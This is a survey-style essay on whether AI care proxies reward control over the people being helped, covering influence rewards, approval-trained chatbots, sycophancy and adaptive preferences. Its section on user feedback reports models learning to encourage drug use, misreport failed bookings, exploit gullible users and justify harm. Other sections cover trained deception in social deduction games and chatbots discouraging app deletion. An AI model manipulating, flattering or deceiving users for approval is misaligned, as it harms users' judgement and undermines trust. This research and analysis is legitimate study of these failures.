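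With two equal weights and ρ = −1, payoffs of 4 and 10 score 5.71. If the agent with 4 gives up 1 to destroy 5 of the other's, the payoffs become 3 and 5, and the score falls to 3.75. If a helper with 10 destroyed 1 of its own, the score would fall to 5.54, whereas giving that 1 to the other agent would raise it to 6.43.

In versions of Cleanup and Harvest, Wei and colleagues' agents achieved higher total rewards and greater equality than inequity-averse agents. But their agents also used expected future rewards instead of past ones, so the way they combined payoffs may not explain all of the improvement.

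Heitzig and Potham apply the same principle to people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. If person h has power I_h, the total for everyone is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h),

where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. They require P to rise whenever any one person's power rises, and also when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. The helper's own power is not part of the sum, so the helper has no position of its own to envy or feel guilty about.

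The table shows how this works for two people when ξ is 1.

| Change | Weaker person's power (bits) | Stronger person's power (bits) | P (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0.68 |
| The stronger person gains 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.83 |
| The stronger person loses 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 bit moves to the weaker person | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The stronger person loses 1.3 and the weaker gains 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.70 |

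Levelling down lowers P, even though it makes the two people equal. The helper can still affect everyone's power and gains by doing so, but it never gains by reducing one person's power unless someone else benefits. This is strong evidence that levelling down comes from the rule for combining payoffs, not from the helper's control over them.

The objective still rewards some harmful control. In the last row of the table, the helper takes more from the stronger person than it gives to the weaker one, and P rises slightly. A strong aversion to inequality also limits how far gains to some people can offset losses to others. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, raising k other people's power from 1 bit each to any level cannot offset reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 2, for example, no gain to three other people would offset that loss.

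If the helper is meant to care for both people in the table, it has harmed one of them to help the other. Measuring their power more accurately would not change this. A similar formula would not help either, because any continuous rule that always favours moving power from the stronger to the weaker will also favour some transfers in which power is lost.

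## Is rewarding influence over others already a reward for control?

An influence reward is a reward for control by definition, since an agent earns it by changing what other agents do, whether or not the change is good for them. But researchers proposed it to help agents coordinate, not to measure what is good for anyone, so its failures are weak evidence about why the other proxies for care fail.

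### How the reward works

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues wanted agents to learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. Each agent's reward is αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game, c is its influence on the other agents, and α and β are weights.

To find c, they compare what another agent does with what it would have done if the influencer had acted differently. Let p(a_j | a_k, s_j) be the probability that agent j takes action a_j in situation s_j after agent k takes action a_k. Averaging this over everything k might have done, weighted by how likely each action was, gives p(a_j | s_j), which is how j would act if it took no account of k. The influence of k on j is the divergence between the two distributions:

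c = Σ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) log₂ [p(a_j | a_k, s_j) / p(a_j | s_j)],

where the sum covers j's possible actions. If there are several other agents, k's influence on each is added up.

Suppose j goes left with probability 0.9 after one signal and 0.1 after the other, and k sends the two signals equally often. On average, j goes left half the time. Whichever signal k sends, it earns

0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

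It earns this whether left leads to food or to a trap, because nothing in the formula depends on what happens to j.

Averaged over k's actions, the reward equals the mutual information between k's action and j's, so Jaques and colleagues describe k as having empowerment over j's actions. The reward is closer to effective empowerment, since it depends on how often k actually takes each action. A helper that maximises influence gains when its actions determine the person's actions, whereas one that maximises her empowerment gains when her actions determine her own future. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between raising another agent's empowerment and gaining influence over its state.

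The formula also gives no reward for predictable help. If k always sends the same signal in a given situation, the two distributions are identical and c is 0. A helper that reminded someone to take her medicine at eight every evening would get no reward for it, even if she would otherwise forget.

### Three experiments

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in Cleanup and Harvest, the apple games that Hughes and colleagues had used to test inequity aversion. In the first experiment, some of the five agents received the influence reward and acted before the others, and their influence was calculated from the other agents' actual policies. In the second, every agent could also send a symbol at each step, and the influence reward applied only to its choice of symbols. In the third, each agent learned to predict what the others would do and used those predictions to estimate its own influence.

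| Agents | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat both the ordinary learners and matched agents that had the same extra information or network but no influence reward. Each version beat inequity aversion in only one of the games. The results come from the best settings found for each method. The Harvest results also leave out runs where one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor raised the group's total.

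One influencer in Cleanup shows how the reward could help. It moved only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered about, so an agent that saw it move could tell that there was an apple out of view. The formula helps explain this behaviour, because an influencer gains only by changing what another agent would do given what that agent already sees. It therefore benefits from revealing something the other agent can't see. The other agent is rewarded for collecting apples, so it has a reason to respond.

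In a simpler test, one agent was stuck in a box, and another could either let it out or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. An ordinary learner never opened the box, but an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. The trapped agent benefited, but its helper was rewarded for changing its behaviour. Locking a free agent in a box might change its behaviour just as much, although the experiment did not offer that option.

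### The freedom to ignore a speaker

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others in uncooperative ways, but they argue that influence through symbolic messages avoids this problem. A listener doesn't have to act on a message, and it learns how to act only from its own reward in the game, so it should respond only to messages that help it.

The second experiment supports this argument. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the choice of symbols on influence alone (α = 0). Across 100 training conditions for both games, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more (the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). This doesn't prove that the messages helped them, since agents that learned the game well may have been better at both using messages and collecting apples. But an agent's influence exceeded its own average in less than 10%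 of steps, which suggests that listeners were selective.

A hypothetical example shows how far this freedom protects a listener. Food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and only the speaker knows which. One listener always trusts the speaker, while another has learned how reliable the speaker is and acts accordingly. Both make mistakes 10% of the time when trying to act on a signal.

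| What the speaker does | Trusting listener finds food | Influence on trusting listener (bits) | Experienced listener finds food | Influence on experienced listener (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the right side | 90% | 0.53 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Names the right side 60% of the time | 58% | 0.53 | 58% | 0.53 |
| Names a side at random | 50% | 0.53 | 50% | 0 |
| Always names the wrong side | 10% | 0.53 | 90% | 0.53 |

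Being free to ignore a speaker protects the experienced listener from harm but does less to ensure good advice. The listener ignores the random speaker and does the opposite of what the liar suggests, so it never does worse than it would by guessing. However, a speaker that is right only 60% of the time has as much influence as one that is always right, so the influence reward gives it no incentive to improve. It would have some incentive if listeners followed less reliable speakers less often.

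Jaques and colleagues also warn that their result may depend on repeated interactions, in which a speaker that lies eventually loses its influence. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to persuade other language models that did not learn during the training. The trained models played a character who secretly sides with a werewolf, and they earned reward when other players voted for an innocent player the model had chosen rather than for the werewolf. All five trained models got better at steering votes, and the werewolf's side won more often, which was against the interests of most of the players they persuaded.

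Learning from its own reward doesn't always protect an agent either. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had two copies of a small language model play this game. When both learned in the ordinary way, they ended up defecting and averaged 1 point per round each. The researchers then trained one copy over a longer period, so that it could learn how its behaviour affected the other's learning. It cooperated just enough to keep the other cooperating, then gradually stopped. It ended with 3.96 points per round and the other with 0.10, although the other was free to defect and had learned only from its own score.

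The same method helped both players in the stag hunt, a game where the best result requires cooperation, raising their average from 1.30 points each to 3.96. In both games, the shaping agent was rewarded for its own points and not for influence, so neither result tests the influence reward directly. But they show that the same kind of power over another agent's learning can help or harm that agent, depending on what the agent with the power is trying to achieve.

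Rewarding agents for being influenced can weaken the safeguard further. In *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), two simulated agents moved around a circle and earned reward both for influencing each other and for being influenced. One agent also earned points when the other was in a particular half of the circle, and it learned to guide the other there even though the other got no points for going. Guiding the other agent was harder when neither was rewarded for being influenced. The best Cleanup result in Jaques and colleagues' first experiment also came from a setting that rewarded agents for being influenced, so those agents had a reason to respond to influence even when responding did not help them get apples.

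### Adding a measure of benefit

Rewarding influence can also lock agents into a poor arrangement, even when no agent exploits another. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a game where two agents share 11 points if they both rescue animal A, 7 if they both rescue B and 5 if they both rescue C, but lose 30 if one goes for A and the other for B. The paper compares its own method, which encourages coordination only when it has led to good results, with two that maximise mutual information in slightly different ways from Jaques and colleagues' method. Those two were more likely to settle on B or C. Agents that reliably rescue B together are already well coordinated, so a reward for coordination gives them no reason to switch to A.

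*PIMAEX* (2025) adds a term that multiplies an agent's influence by the reward of the agent it influences. In the food example, suppose finding food is worth 1 and finding nothing 0. With a trusting listener, a speaker that always names the right side would score 0.53 × 0.9 ≈ 0.48 on this term, and one that always names the wrong side would score about 0.05. The speaker would no longer have any reason to lie, although it still could.

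Used alone, this term would still reward a harmful kind of control. A listener that could see the food would find it every time, but the speaker would have no influence and would score 0. By blocking the listener's view, the speaker could make the listener depend on it and raise its own score to 0.48, even though the listener would then find food only 90% of the time. Scoring the speaker on the listener's reward, without multiplying by influence, would remove this incentive.

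Another option is to reward only influence that moves people towards the truth. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a game where crew members try to identify an imposter. A crew member earned reward when its message made the others more confident about who the imposter really was. The imposter's reward used the same term with its sign reversed, so it gained by misleading them. Crews that were also trained to interpret messages won twice as often as crews trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But crew members sometimes made up evidence to convince the others, and the reward did not penalise this as long as the others reached the right conclusion.

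### Is this evidence for the shared-cause view?

Both tests give the results that the shared-cause view predicts, but the no-shaping test does so almost automatically. If an agent cannot affect what others do, its influence is always 0, so it has no reason to harm them to gain influence, but also no reason to open the box or show where the apples are. The exact-measure test is more straightforward, because the 0.53 bits in the example is already an exact measure of influence, and a speaker can still earn it by leading a trusting listener away from food.

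A narrower no-shaping test would let the speaker inform the listener but not send it false signals. The listener would then find food 90% of the time. This supports the shared-cause view, but multiplying influence by the listener's reward would also make the speaker honest, without taking away its power to lie. So we could call either the power to mislead or the lack of any term for the listener's good the cause.

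On one reading, influence is the clearest case for the shared-cause view because the reward is itself for control. Jaques and colleagues describe the reward in much the same way. With the other proxies, it takes some work to show that a helper can gain from control.

On the other reading, the failures of influence rewards don't support the shared-cause view. That view concerns rewards that measure care by the state of the agent being helped, and influence rewards were never meant to measure care. Recent work such as *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses them to improve coordination. They have no term for anyone's good, so it is unsurprising that they sometimes fail to help, and this doesn't show that empowerment or goal inference fails for the same reason.

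The second reading is more convincing, partly because the influence reward worked well. If rewarding control were enough to make a proxy fail, influence should have been the worst of the four, but in Harvest two of its three versions beat inequity aversion by a wide margin. The influenced agents there had their own rewards, played the same game many times and could learn which signals were worth following. Someone who asks a helper about a medical decision she will make only once has much less chance to learn whether to trust the helper.

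## Do language models shape the people whose reactions they are trained on?

Training a language model on users' approval can reward it for changing what those users believe or do, and models trained on simulated users have learned to do this. Experiments with real people show that a chatbot's flattery can affect their judgement. Because these findings come from separate studies, they do not yet show that any commercial chatbot has learned from its users' ratings to change those users.

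Developers can treat a user's approval as a sign of care. Like the four proxies, approval is a state of the agent being helped, so it can be used to test whether the shared-cause view applies more widely. The view can explain harm from a real chatbot only if the reward favours shaping users, training produces a model that shapes them, and people change as a result. A chatbot might instead flatter people because it learned to from human writing.

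### How approval becomes a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it, often with a preference model, a separate program that learns which answers people prefer and supplies the reward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also use synthetic data based on written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role.

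Some of this feedback comes from paid annotators, but developers can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users are easier to exploit than annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user reveals a good deal about herself in the conversation she then rates. Unlike the coding assistant that learned from fixed texts, a chatbot that developers keep retraining on new conversations could also gain by changing its users.

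*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem *social reward hacking*. In ordinary reward hacking, a program raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, an AI system uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring it a short-term reward, such as a good rating or a longer conversation, but harm the person's long-term well-being. The definition covers changing both what the person wants and how well she thinks the system has served her.

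Kirk and colleagues present no new data, but they give examples such as Replika companion chatbots that dissuaded users from deleting the app. They suggest that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because it is then hard to notice.

A chatbot can also win approval without changing anyone. A man who is sure he was right in an argument may rate a chatbot highly for agreeing with him, even if he is no surer afterwards. Approval is still a poor measure of care in that case.

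### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models, or copies of the same one, played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

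| Type of conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful that the user already wanted to do | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Say that it had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | The user's good experience after taking the action | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
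| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. This is good evidence that training can produce a model that acts on such a reward, but weaker evidence that real users would provide the reward, because the simulated users were designed to react in exploitable ways.

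Not all four cases support the shared-cause view. In the therapy and politics conversations, users already had the desires or opinions that the model endorsed, so the model could earn approval without changing them. Under the no-shaping test, it would still gain by endorsing a harmful plan. Measuring approval more accurately would not help, because the users really did approve. The better explanation is that approval reflects what people like to hear, which supports the proxy-specific view.

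In the booking conversations, the model raised its score by giving the user a false belief. Removing its ability to mislead her would prevent this, but so would scoring it on whether she had a ticket. The example therefore does not support one view over the other.

The advice conversations fit the shared-cause view best. These users were undecided, and the model scored higher by getting them to take an action they would then enjoy. This gain would disappear if the model could not affect their decisions, but would remain even if the score measured their enjoyment perfectly. However, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up, which provides the clearest case of shaping, is unrealistic.

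#### When few users are vulnerable

Most people would probably not thank a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only some users gave exploitable feedback. They described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else appropriately. This happened even when the model was not told who was gullible.

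Even so small a group can matter. Suppose that 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the rest approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets approval 98% of the time, and one that encourages everyone gets it 2% of the time. A model that can tell the groups apart can give each what it wants and get approval every time. Once a model gives the other 98% sound advice, it can raise its score only by exploiting the remaining 2%.

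#### What the attempted remedies did

Williams and colleagues found that mixing standard safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's results on safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence.

They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the original training. When only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, the trained model's results were no different from the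 starting model's.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate. But the result suggests that a helper's stated concern for someone is little evidence of care.

#### How far the result extends

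The experiment hardly tests gradual influence. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as 10 steps, but the training was unstable and did not make the model significantly more harmful than training over one or two. Under the theory of changing goals, a system that plans far ahead may accept lower approval at first to change someone, and these models had little opportunity to learn to do this.

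Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on feedback can lead models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. Earlier research on recommender systems had also found incentives to influence users.

### How people rate conversations that may disempower them

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or collaborate with its researchers, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from a week in December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations. They consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

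This definition differs from information-theoretic empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect the future. Someone with many options would still be disempowered under the new definition if a chatbot had misled her about them. Losing a skill would count only if she needed it to understand the world or to judge and act by her own values.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion, or a user might let it make her moral judgements. The most common severe form was potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was found in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

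The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have taken actions that did not fit their values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since people may not notice the harm or return to mention it.

Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted against their values, probably because the signs of this often included regret. User ratings may therefore be least useful as a warning when users do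 not realise that anything has gone wrong.

All of this evidence is correlational. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated more careful answers. It is also unclear how much Claude influenced them, because users in conversations that risked distorting their beliefs often sought validation and built on it. The potential for disempowerment in rated conversations rose over the year to late 2025, but this may partly reflect changes in who gave ratings or how much they disclosed.

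### What developers' rewards favour

The user ratings suggest that training on raw approval would reward some harmful conversations, but the rewards developers use may differ. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from sets of increasing size. The rate of disempowering answers changed little as the sets grew, so the preference model did not strongly favour such answers or reliably discourage them.

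The researchers used a noisy method to classify the answers, so the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured. The prompts were also artificial. Still, this test is more relevant to commercial training than the ratings alone, because it examines the kind of model that supplies the reward.

There is also evidence that training on approval has made commercial chatbots more agreeable. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about why people choose agreeable chatbots, cites OpenAI's May 2025 analysis of problems with its GPT-4o model and earlier research by Anthropic. Both support the idea that rewarding the answers people like encourages flattery. They do not show that models earn the reward by changing people, since agreeing with what someone already thinks may be enough to earn it.

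### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people who ask a chatbot about personal conflicts (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the posters' behaviour in 51% of cases.

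The researchers then ran three randomised experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. The endorsing version agreed with users about as often as leading commercial models do.

| Participants' ratings after the chat | Effect of endorsement compared with disapproval |
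|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

This is strong evidence that a chatbot's attitude can change what people think and intend to do, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. But they had no neutral version, since people often took neutral replies as approval, so the difference may come partly from the disapproving chatbot making people less sure of themselves. The experiment also measured intentions immediately after one conversation, so the results would not include a later apology.

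Neither a less human style nor a label saying the answer came from an AI significantly reduced the effect on people's judgement. People who saw the adviser as more objective were affected more strongly. In the live experiment, the version that made people less willing to repair a relationship also earned better ratings, so a developer who trained on those ratings would reward that version. However, the researchers set the chatbot's attitude themselves, so the experiment does not show that training on ratings produces it.

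*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result across a wider range of decisions. The experiment involved 1,500 people and 30 decision tasks from economics and the social sciences. The AI system used flattering language and gave disproportionate weight to considerations that supported people's initial leanings. Its advice still moved them away from those leanings on average, contrary to most surveyed experts' predictions. The information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery, although making the system more flattering weakened the effect.

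These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues on judgement. A flattering adviser can leave people better informed than before while still correcting them less than a franker adviser would. The findings on what people like conflict, since Schwardmann found that participants did not prefer greater flattery. One possible reason is that people want reassurance about a quarrel more than about an economic decision.

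In an experiment by Hall and Hart, as Lee describes it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its usual settings. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies that explained their thinking in more depth. The chatbot with its usual settings had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

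Real people sometimes prefer the chatbot that helps their judgement less. A reward based on approval would favour flattery more in some kinds of conversation than in others, and a single average rating could hide the difference.

### Emotional dependence on ChatGPT

Flattery can affect someone within minutes, whereas dependence may take weeks to develop. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied this longer-term effect in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Most people rarely had emotional conversations with ChatGPT, but a small group had them often. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend were generally more likely to show signs of loneliness or dependence in their conversations.

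These are correlations, and lonely people may be more likely to seek company from a chatbot. So the researchers also ran a randomised trial in which 981 people completed 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal conversations, practical ones or any topic they liked.

By the end, participants were on average less lonely but also spent less time socialising with other people. Those who used ChatGPT most became more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less. This result is correlational because the trial did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, which suggests some of the influence may run in the other direction.

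The comparison between voice and text comes closer to showing cause and effect. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who used either the neutral or the engaging voice reported less loneliness and emotional dependence than those who used text. This advantage shrank with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but it was unclear whether users responded with more emotion.

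Adjusting for time spent could hide part of the harm if an engaging voice keeps people talking for longer. The heaviest users were most often in the group with the engaging voice and no set topic, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. A developer who rewarded longer conversations would have reason to favour such a voice, although the trial did not train ChatGPT on how long people talked or how they felt. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT caused the overall changes in loneliness and socialising.

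## When is changing a person part of caring for them?

Changing someone can be part of caring for them if the carer does it for that person's sake and would stop if it harmed them. Teachers, therapists and parents all change the people they look after, so the shared-cause view is wrong if it treats changing a person as a failure in itself. A narrower version may still hold, in which care proxies fail because they reward changes in a person whether or not those changes are good for them.

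### Shaping as part of care

Teaching a pupil means changing their beliefs, wants or abilities. *Constructive Alignment* collects cases where people accept attempts to change what someone wants. Aristotle thought that moral education should train a child's desires through practice. Public health campaigns try to make smokers want to stop. Feminist scholars have argued that unequal power shapes women's preferences about work and obedience, so taking those preferences at face value may help preserve the inequality.

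A helper that avoided all influence would also fail people. Someone who wanted exactly the same things at thirty as at six would have missed most of growing up. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

The no-shaping test doesn't answer this objection. It can show that an outcome depends on shaping, but someone still has to judge whether the outcome is bad.

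Carroll and colleagues give a formal version of the same difficulty. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she feels energetic and wants it to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. This case has the same mathematical model as the case of Bob, whom an AI system turns into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet an objective that uses only the structure of the model must give the same result for both. Carroll and colleagues add that even Diana's case is debatable, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone.

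### Craving and the burning house

Buddhism takes the objection further. According to the second of the Four Noble Truths, suffering arises from craving, and according to the third, it ends when craving ends. Someone who wants to relieve another person's suffering may therefore have to help change what that person wants.

Buddhist teachers call the methods this may require "skilful means", or teaching suited to what the listener can understand at the time. The best-known illustration is a parable in the third chapter of Wisdom Library's *The Lotus Sutra*, a translation of one of the most popular Mahāyāna scriptures. A rich man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He considers carrying them out, but the only doorway is narrow. When he shouts to them to run, they keep playing because they don't know what a fire is. So he tells them that toys they love are waiting outside: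 three kinds of cart, drawn by a sheep, a deer and an ox. They rush out, and he gives each of them a splendid ox-drawn cart, better than the ones he described.

The Buddha asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father deceived the children. Śāriputra says he did not, and that it would not have been deception even if he had given them nothing, because the father meant to save them. Many readers would call the promise a lie but excuse it. Either way, the father plausibly cared for the children by misleading them.

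The father, though, gives his children a false belief and relies on their existing love of toys, without changing what they want. His action is also easier to accept because the danger is real, he tries a plain warning first, and the children learn the truth within minutes. *The Parable of the Vehicles* (Reeves, 2026) describes skilful means as a way for a teacher to lead others to realise their own potential. This suggests that the method should also leave people more capable, so it would not justify keeping the children dependent on promises of carts.

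The same chapter shows how hard it can be for the recipient to judge such methods. Śāriputra had believed that he had already reached nirvana, and when he learns that the earlier teaching was provisional, he first thinks that the demon Māra may be impersonating the Buddha. He decides otherwise after listening further, partly because he is sure that Māra does not teach the true path, but a listener without that confidence could not tell skilful means from a trick.

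Śāriputra's defence of the father depends on the father's intention, and such a defence is difficult to apply to a helper that learns from reward. If a designer allowed a helper to deceive people whenever it meant well, the designer could not rely on the helper's own account of its intentions, since the model that Williams and colleagues trained justified even harmful advice as good for the user.

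### Closing the gap from either side

Doctor and colleagues define care as concern for the relief of stress, and they mention that stress is relative to a target that changes. Sullberg makes a related point about active inference, a theory in which an agent tries to reduce the gap between what it expects and what it encounters. The agent can do this by acting on the world or by revising its own model. Similarly, a helper that wants to close the gap between another person's wants and her situation can improve her situation or persuade her to want less.

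Suppose a woman likes to walk 10 kilometres but can manage only 4 after a knee injury. A helper can guide her through exercises, which take 3 hours of its time for each kilometre she regains, or persuade her that long walks don't matter, which takes 1 hour for each kilometre she gives up. Closing the 6-kilometre gap takes 18 hours with exercises and 6 with persuasion. A helper that minimises her stress in the least time will talk her out of long walks.

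If her knee could never heal, a good friend might also help her care less about long walks and more about something else. The persuasion and its effect on the gap could be the same in both cases. But in the first case she gives up something she could have had, and the size of the gap at the end doesn't reflect this.

Buddhist teachers would not accept a small gap as proof of success either. They distinguish craving from wholesome desire, such as the wish to help others, and they traditionally call indifference the "near enemy" of equanimity, a fault easily mistaken for the virtue. The bodhisattva's vow to help all beings gives the person who takes it far more to be troubled about, so an agent that wanted only to minimise its own stress would never take it.

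Minimising stress can also fail in the opposite direction. The children in the burning house are enjoying themselves, so they have very little stress if stress is the gap between what they want and what they have. A helper that waited for signs of distress would act too late. Doctor and colleagues' other definition, the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal one, does count the children as stressed. But a designer who uses that definition has to know what the optimal state is, which care proxies were supposed to make unnecessary.

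### A formula for boundless care

Laukkonen and colleagues use active inference to express care as a formula. The formula is a version of free energy, a quantity that is high when an agent's model fits its observations badly. The model specifies how observations depend on the AI system's own state and other people's well-being, how both depend on the system's policy, and how likely each policy is at the outset. An extra weight increases the system's attention to signs of distress.

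If the system expects people to be well, signs of distress conflict with its expectations, and it can reduce the conflict by helping. But the formula does not guarantee that the system will expect people to be well. A system that confidently expected everyone to be miserable could have low free energy when they were miserable. Laukkonen and colleagues fill this gap in their text by describing other people's suffering as an error that the system should correct.

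The formula does not distinguish between satisfying someone's wants and changing them, because well-being is a single variable that the policy can affect by any route. Suppose the system could either find a woman a job or persuade her that she is happier without one. If both policies led to the same well-being, the same observations and the same state of the system, their free energy would differ only if their initial probabilities did. A designer could discourage persuasion by giving it a lower initial probability, but would first have to decide which kinds to discourage.

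The extra weight on distress does not help, because someone who has stopped wanting a job shows no distress about lacking one. Laukkonen and colleagues also want the system to pursue benevolent goals over many timescales, so that it can accept suffering that a longer-term goal requires, as parents do. This might stop a helper from picking up a child who is learning to walk, but not from permanently lowering someone's ambitions, because that person may never feel distress about the change.

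### When people learn to want less

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses people whose wants shrink to fit their circumstances. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference, which forms through a process that the fox neither chooses nor notices. He contrasts this with deliberate character planning, which may lead to the same contentment but in which people set out to change their own desires. He mentions Buddhism as a philosophy that recommends such planning.

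A helper that talks someone out of a want without her noticing produces something like the fox's change of mind. The helper might also make her situation worse and let her adapt on her own. If it closed the library, for instance, she might eventually lose interest in books.

Martha Nussbaum gives a real example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). A group of malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, had no reliable supply of clean water but apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently, after which they demanded improvements. The programme widened the gap between what the women wanted and what they had, so a helper that minimised stress would have had a reason to prevent the programme, at least until the water arrived.

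Nussbaum defends a list of basic capabilities, such as bodily health, that everyone should have whether or not they ask for them. A helper with such a list could recognise that the women lacked something important. But outsiders can also use such a list as an excuse to override people. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader tries to prevent this by defining adaptive preferences more narrowly. For her, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, developed under conditions that did not support flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. She does not assume that people with such preferences are unable to choose for themselves, and she recommends that development workers discuss possible changes with them.

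This suggests that we can check a suspected adaptive preference with less persuasion by improving someone's conditions and seeing whether she still has the preference. The check isn't neutral, because better conditions also shape people, but it leaves more of the decision to her.

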